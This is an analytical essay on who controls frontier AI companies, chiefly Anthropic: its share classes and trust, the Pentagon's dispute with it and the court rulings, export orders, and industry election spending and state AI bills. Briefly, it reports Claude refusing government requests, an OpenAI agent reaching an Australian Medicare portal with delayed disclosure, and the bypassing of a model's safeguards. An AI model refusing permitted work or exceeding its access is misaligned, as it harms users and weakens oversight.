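| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide | Share of profits |
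|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of matters | No |

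Founder LLC's single Class F share decides "almost everything" on which shareholders vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If all Class A shareholders, including the founders, voted against Founder LLC, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%.

The founders own Class A shares too. After the share sale each had about 3.2% of that class, according to figures in the Financial Express. Their combined votes are therefore:

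one founder's own shares: 3.2% × 49.9% ≈ 1.6% of all votes

seven founders' own shares: 7 × 1.6% = 11.2%

with Founder LLC: 50.1% + 11.2% = 61.3%

The founders hold about 61% of the votes, and everyone else has the remaining 38.7%. The 61% is slightly too high, because the founders' holdings include some options and stock units that don't carry votes yet. The founders own only about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

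Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can direct its 50.1% of the votes. If no four agree, those votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which is a real sacrifice of wealth but would barely reduce their control. If they did so and the recipients voted independently, the founders' own shares would carry about 2.2% of the votes instead of 11.2%, but their total share of the votes would still be 52.3%. Giving away shares also doesn't always mean giving away their votes. Amodei, for example, holds irrevocable proxies that let him vote 4.6 million shares belonging to charitable funds.

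Founder LLC's share disappears once it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Outside shareholders still could not replace the whole board at once, because directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

### What the trust can do

The founders do not control the whole board. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Founder LLC can normally decide who fills the other three seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's power and the founders' votes should not be added together, because they apply to different decisions. The founders can win a general shareholder vote with 61%, but they can't use those votes to dismiss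 the trust's directors.

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit notes, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it. Four of the seven directors should be enough, unless this is one of the board decisions that require more than a simple majority.

The trust's directors and the founders would have to agree to change the mission. Under Delaware's general rule, the board has to propose a change to a company's certificate of incorporation and holders of a majority of the votes have to approve it. If the two groups agreed, no other shareholder could stop them.

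A court might enforce the existing purpose, but few people can sue to make it do so. In Delaware, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against purpose if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, so the listing has made such a lawsuit possible for many more investors. The people affected by Anthropic's conduct can't sue, even if the directors ignore their interests. Judges would also defer heavily to the directors, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have made it.

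The trustees' indirect control over the chief executive has other weak points. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of them. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations. She is the company's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. She can't choose the trust's directors, but her seat gives management a say in who sits on the board that supervises it.

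### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and don't share in its profits. In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

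The trustees have much less reason than an investor to put profit first, but the public can't choose or remove them. Even if a trust restrained the founders perfectly, the people affected by Claude would still be subject to decisions they don't control. Pettit objects to a kind master for the same reason.

A large enough majority of investors have been able to terminate Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes Anthropic's structure more workable than OpenAI's, because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a weakness. If stockholders can remove the trust's powers, the threat alone might stop trustees from acting against stockholders' interests.

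Both views imply that the trust can't sacrifice much profit for long. Fried approves of that limit because he wants the arrangement to last. The objection in the post is that a trust unable to defy investors may fail when it is most needed.

The post also criticised Anthropic for referring to a "supermajority" without giving percentages. The certificate of incorporation later gave some. According to passages quoted in the newsletter article *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one way to change the trust's powers before the share sale was to win 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own. The original plan was for the required majority to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

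The founders' new share changes who could use such a switch. If the 85% threshold applied to the votes after the listing, and Founder LLC's votes counted towards it, outside investors could never reach it alone. The founders would start with 61.3% and need another 23.7 percentage points, about 61% of everybody else's votes. The trust would be safer from investors, but any move against it would need the support of the executives it is supposed to oversee, and they would be much closer to the threshold than anybody else.

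Nobody knows how the trustees would use their power in a serious dispute, because Anthropic hasn't had one in public. If they tried to replace Amodei, they would face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board, because the other six founders hold senior positions and much of the staff might follow them.

### Founder control without a trust

Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes at Meta because some of its shares carry ten votes each. Musk has 85% at SpaceX. Palantir's Class F shares give Karp and two other founders just under half of the votes as long as the three together keep a minimum holding, and their other shares can take the total higher. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

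| Company | Who can remove its chief executive | Who can change its mission | Who can sue over its mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A board that the Foundation appoints | The Foundation and the board, within the attorneys general's conditions | The attorneys general and large shareholders |
| Anthropic | A board on which the trust elects four of seven directors | The board and the founders together | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million worth of shares |
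| Meta | A board that Zuckerberg can elect | Zuckerberg | Nobody |
| SpaceX | A board that Musk can elect | Musk | Nobody |
| Palantir | A board that the three founders can usually elect | The founders | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose board Page and Brin can elect | Alphabet | Nobody |

"Nobody" in the last column means that the mission itself creates no legal duty, though investors could still sue if a company lied to them about it. SpaceXAI once had a stronger legal commitment because xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. xAI had given up that status by May 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

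Anthropic's founders together have about the same share of general votes as Zuckerberg does at Meta, but seven people share those votes, and they can't elect most of the board. Six colleagues can outvote Amodei, the chief executive, and four directors can dismiss him, so he has more people to persuade than Zuckerberg or Musk. However, those six colleagues have worked with him for years and left OpenAI with him, so they are less likely to oppose him than strangers would be.

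Founder control can protect a company's mission from investors who care only about the next quarter, but it can also let a founder ignore investors who are worried about harm. Meta resisted shareholder activists for years when they raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The agreement came from legal pressure after shareholders' votes had failed.

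### Pledges and conduct

A company can withdraw a pledge much more easily than it can change its charter. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

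The change follows from Anthropic's argument that if it stopped alone, a less careful developer could take the lead. But Anthropic knew about competitors when it made the promise, and the promise was most valuable as a restraint when keeping it would hurt the company. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead still gets to decide whether its lead is large enough.

No one could have expected the trust to stop the change through the board. *The Trust*, from the anonymous blog Parallax, points out that the directors the trust had elected became a majority only on 14 April, seven weeks after the change. An earlier version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, which gave the trustees a chance to object but no veto. The episode is therefore good evidence against relying on voluntary pledges, but little evidence of how the present board would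 behave.

Anthropic's finances would now make a long pause harder as well. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. One year's commitments would take all of that revenue, leaving none for salaries. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised more, so it could survive a pause. But the directors would have to defend the cost to investors who had just bought the shares.

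Companies have nevertheless held back some products. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, and both turned away people who would have paid. One would expect this sort of sacrifice from a company restrained by its mission.

But a cautious ordinary company might have made the same decisions, since a model that helped criminals break into banks could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Both companies kept the capability and chose who else could use it. This kind of restraint protects the public from a dangerous product, but it leaves the company's power intact or even increases it.

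Anthropic's record on limiting its founders' control is mixed. The founders voluntarily gave a trust the right to elect most of the board, which no founder of Meta, SpaceX or Palantir has done. But when new investors had reduced the founders' stakes to a small minority, they created a share that preserved their voting majority. The prospectus justifies this by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the judgement comes from the founders' own company and lets them keep power they would otherwise have lost.

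### Employees

Employees can restrain leaders without legal power over them, though not always permanently. After staff protests in 2018, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon. By spring 2026, however, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Axios.

OpenAI's employees had far more influence in 2023, but they used it to restore the chief executive. Staff restrain leaders only when they disagree with them. Many also own shares, so their interests may be closer to the investors' than to the public's. Anthropic's listing could make its staff a weaker or stronger check, because employees whose fortunes depend on the share price have a reason to keep quiet, while those who have sold enough shares can afford to resign. Most will remain dependent on the share price for the first few months, because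 non-founder employees could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, and most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

Resignations usually restrain leaders less than collective protests do. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and promised to do more. Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure strengthened a competitor that he presumably considered more careful. Coxon, who criticised both companies when he left Anthropic, had no obviously better company to join, and Anthropic lost little of its workforce when he resigned.

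People who leave OpenAI to start their own companies don't necessarily build stronger restraints. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, both founded AI companies, but according to Gioino, neither adopted a structure in which guardians could override investors.

Automation could weaken even collective protests. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its typical engineer was producing roughly eight times as much code a day as in 2024, as the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Imagine a company the size of OpenAI in 2023, where 700 of the 770 employees walk out. The 70 who stay are 9% of the staff. If each of them can do eight times as much work as before, they can do what 560 people used to do:

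70 × 8 = 560, or about 73% of the work of 770 people

The company would be damaged but could probably carry on, whereas in 2023 such a walkout might have destroyed it. The calculation overstates the current effect, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress, many employees don't write any, and the 70 people willing to stay may not include the ones who understand how the newest model works. A few researchers with rare knowledge could even have more influence than before, because each of them now directs so much of the work.

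People who leave can also take what they know to a competitor, which may worry a chief executive more than losing their labour. This threat will be weaker if the company's newest model, which stays behind when they leave, does most of the research.

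## Who prevails when an AI company and a government disagree?

A government has powers over a company that the company's trustees and staff lack, such as the power to ban its products or prosecute its executives. In 2026 the US government used several of these powers against Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything the law allows.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

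American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

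Amodei thought his own product, Claude, was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic's argument concerned existing law, which it said was not written to address some of what AI makes possible.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on emergency production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

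At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the Pentagon had another frontier supplier on the day it dropped Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the customer to OpenAI.

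### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

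On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

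The appeals court in Washington was considering a broader law. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), it covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology, so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

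On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought they were irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

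The rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she applied. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the Washington majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court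 to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did a company overrule the government, or did the government punish a refusal to sell?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, since the alternative was a flat ban, but an officer in the middle of an operation would still have had to ask a supplier for permission. Amodei has said that the limits concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

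The Pentagon also had reason to doubt that Claude would follow instructions. PJ Media notes that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later built a national security version meant to handle more of these tasks.

The best argument against Anthropic concerns surveillance. If the law has a gap, Congress should fill it, and voters can remove members who fill it badly. When a company fills the gap through its terms of service, it makes a rule about how the state may treat citizens, who have no say in it. The argument applies less to autonomous weapons, because any manufacturer may say that its product isn't fit for a particular purpose.

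On the other reading, Anthropic only declined to sell a service, and refusing to supply something, such as landmines, does not put a company in command of the army. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many to choose from. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

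Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic very little. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of the company's revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's compute, and both also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, his order would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic, and Anthropic might not have survived if they had chosen the military. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but no court has confirmed that figure or awarded it damages.

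The Pentagon was right that it need not buy software with limits it rejects, and Anthropic was right that its refusal to remove those limits was no reason to cut it off from everyone else. The court rulings so far have led to roughly that outcome. But the Washington ruling worries companies that never expected to be treated as security risks. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that Anthropic told the court the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that by July a defence bill in Congress included a ban on designating a domestic company a security risk for declining contract terms.

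Altman publicly asked whether an elected government or private companies should hold more power. His question leaves out the divisions within a government, which make it harder to answer than it first looks to most supporters of democracy. Anthropic's opponents were a president and his defence secretary. A federal judge, also part of the government, found that these two had broken the law, and Congress had not settled the surveillance question in dispute. On Pettit's account of domination, a president who can ruin a company for criticising him holds the same kind of uncontrolled power as a company that can rewrite an army's rules.

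Anthropic's refusal also did little to restrain the government. It kept Claude out of two kinds of work, but the Pentagon could ask OpenAI or Google instead. One company's limits can stop a government from doing something only if competing companies impose them too.

### The state's instruments

Governments have several ways to make a company comply short of nationalising it, and they have used most of them on AI companies or their suppliers.

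| Instrument | Use so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026 | In force, though Anthropic is seeking a rehearing |
| Export controls on chips | The United States restricted sales to China | Nvidia lost much of that market |
| Export controls on models | The United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both for just under three weeks |
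| Emergency production powers | Hegseth threatened to use them on Anthropic | He chose the supply chain designation instead |
| Investigations | Attorneys general in two states examined OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI accepted conditions |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Available since August 2026 | Too new to judge |

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an export order telling the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

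The government apparently issued the order because it thought it had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and regarded the model's hacking skills as an export risk. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* attributes this explanation to 9to5Mac. Anthropic replied that the problem was "relatively simple". Appwrite noted at the time that the government had not disclosed its full technical basis for the order, which made it hard for outsiders to tell who was right. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court in June, which is a reason to want the evidence published but doesn't show that the order was retaliation.

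American law exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency in court. Officials can therefore impose export controls faster than a supply chain designation and with less risk that a judge will stop them. That makes export controls a good tool against a dangerous model, but it would also make them attractive to an administration that wanted to hurt a company it disliked.

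Governments have used emergency production powers on AI companies only lightly. In October 2023 President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to go much further and make a company provide its model for uses it had refused. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act would allow it.

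Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. A frontier company could survive that fine, but the Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power may matter more because it could shut the company out of a market of about 450 million people.

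### What companies can withhold

The government found some of Anthropic's products hard to replace. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within a week of Trump's order, some on the same day. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into classified systems, gave itself six months to stop using it. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

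Officials also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's contract, but it could still offer the government a way to find and fix software flaws before an enemy used them. This leverage lasts only until a competitor catches up, which on recent evidence takes months.

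Companies also know things about their models that governments don't. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic answered that models on the Pentagon's systems don't change, and that the company cannot reach them, see what users type or shut them down. The government did not rebut this and later backed away from its claim. Officials had made a formal national security finding on a technical point that the company understood better. But the Pentagon has some protection, because it and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

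A government has much less information when a company's agent acts outside any contract with it. OpenAI delayed reporting that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A portal's operators may notice unusual traffic, but OpenAI holds the records of its agent's instructions and actions. During the delay, Australian officials could not use those records to check what the agent had reached or warn anyone affected. Australia can require companies to report such incidents promptly, but that rule would be hard to enforce because a regulator has to learn about an incident before it can punish a company for hiding it.

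A company's most drastic option is to withdraw its service. Trump evidently worried about this, since he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out. Whether a company can cut off a government depends largely on where the model runs. Anthropic could not have switched off the copies on the Pentagon's own systems, but it closed Fable 5 to customers around the world in an evening. A government that wants protection against being cut off should therefore keep a working copy of the model on computers it controls, but few suppliers will offer this to a small customer.

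### States without a supplier of their own

Large states can replace one domestic supplier with another. The United States had OpenAI and Google, and China can block American models because it has capable ones of its own. Most countries have no frontier company, so they depend on a foreign supplier and on that supplier's government.

The US government's Fable 5 order was against an American company, but it restricted foreigners' access. A hospital in Norway or a ministry in Kenya that had built its work around the model would have lost it without warning, though neither country had any part in the decision. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether software used by their international staff could still reach the suspended models. Another law firm, Steptoe, drew a wider lesson in *The AI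 in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, which was that nobody should let critical work depend on a single model. A small state can follow that advice by using several suppliers, but if they are all American, one order from Washington could still cut it off.

Countries without a frontier company can still control what happens in their own markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after giving users more information and more control over how it used their data. Italy is a fairly large market, though, and other EU countries could have enforced the same law. A company might leave a country of two million people that made the same demands. The EU's new powers help its smaller members because a provider that defies the Commission could lose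 access to all 27 countries.

The power to ban a service also doesn't help a state that needs it. Italy could block ChatGPT, but it could not have made OpenAI provide it. A state with enough chips could use an open-weight model instead, though that model might be less capable than the newest closed ones.

### When states get their way

Governments have mostly prevailed when they wanted to stop something and had the legal power to do so. The Pentagon removed Claude from its work, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours, and Italy kept ChatGPT out until OpenAI made changes. In each case the government controlled something the company needed: a contract, permission to serve foreigners, or access to a market.

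Governments have been less successful when they wanted to punish a company more widely. Within a month, Judge Lin stopped the government from cutting Anthropic off from military contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in its share sale while the Pentagon's designation was still in force, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with less money for lawyers, or in a country with weaker courts, might have given in before a judge could help.

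States have also struggled to make companies supply what they do not want to. Hegseth set a deadline, threatened to use emergency powers and labelled Anthropic a security risk, yet the company still has not accepted "all lawful uses". But Hegseth could buy from OpenAI and had little reason to keep pressing, so the case is weaker evidence of corporate strength than it seems.

No company has yet refused to supply a government with something the government urgently needed and could not get elsewhere. That could happen if one AI developer moved far ahead of the others. The government would then have a much stronger reason to use emergency powers, and the company would be much better able to resist. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a poor guide to who would win, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier the same day.

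## Do the companies write the rules that bind them?

A government can win its disputes with a company and still enforce rules that suit the industry. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts any process "through which special interests affect state intervention". Under that definition, a company that corrects a factual mistake in a bill has captured the legislature, so the narrower definition is more useful.

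Rules captured by the companies they regulate may be so weak that nobody has to change anything, or so expensive to follow that only rich companies can comply. Critics usually accuse OpenAI's backers of wanting weak rules and Anthropic of wanting expensive ones.

Companies can influence rules by persuading officials which problems matter, lobbying over the wording of a bill, helping to elect legislators, supplying experts, and writing technical standards that a law later adopts. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about such influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The study records expert opinion from before the industry spent heavily on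 elections, so it is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary review of frontier models is a more recent example. A May draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release, but the order he signed gave it 30, according to PPC Land (2026). A consultant quoted there said Trump had delayed signing the earlier version after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser, David Sacks. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as Fortune (2026) reported. He and the industry wanted much the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered.

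### Spending on the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees led the industry's fight over AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants a single national law with light requirements. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News reviewed federal filings for *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reports that Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

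The filings don't show all of Leading the Future's money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The network also includes a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

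NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the results shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

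Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence because the network backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. The two networks opposed each other most directly over Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress there. Bores lost, possibly because of the attacks on him, although Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents.

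In South Carolina, a committee closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). By then both networks had mostly withdrawn from direct campaigning. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis of federal filings by The Intercept, as summarised by HR NEWS.

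These results can't show how much difference the money made. Voters moved strongly towards the Democrats nationally, and a fair test would compare candidates who received money with similar candidates who didn't. The spending may also have affected politicians it never targeted. A legislator who watched Bores lose might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no filing would record that decision. But two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which gives legislators a reason to fear voters more than donors.

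Winning candidates also don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. But the network can get much of what it wants without a majority in Congress. A well-funded group can block a law more easily than pass one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

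Anthropic's spending raises a similar problem. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's. Both may now help write the federal law that governs Anthropic. They supported regulation before receiving this help, so Anthropic didn't buy their opinions. But it helped choose which supporters of regulation reached Congress, and it could benefit if they listened to it more than to its rivals.

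### Four state bills from draft to law

Anthropic's influence is easiest to trace in SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked Wiener to remove from the bill a proposed state agency for frontier models and the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

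Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured public safety policies, independent assessment and whistleblower protection, and Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53. A July 2025 version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the law Newsom signed in September left them out. Late changes also limited the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to accept companies' federal or European commitments as compliance with California's rules. The law allows this only for reporting safety incidents, and only where the state recognises an equivalent federal rule.

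SB 53 relies heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law lists topics the framework must cover but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Such a law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause development.

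This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise commitment than a vague one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. But the law now lets an outsider, the attorney general, take a developer to court for ignoring its own published framework.

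New York's RAISE Act, written by Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, began as a stricter bill. The version that passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act in December after legislators agreed to change it. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act much closer to SB 53. They also added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

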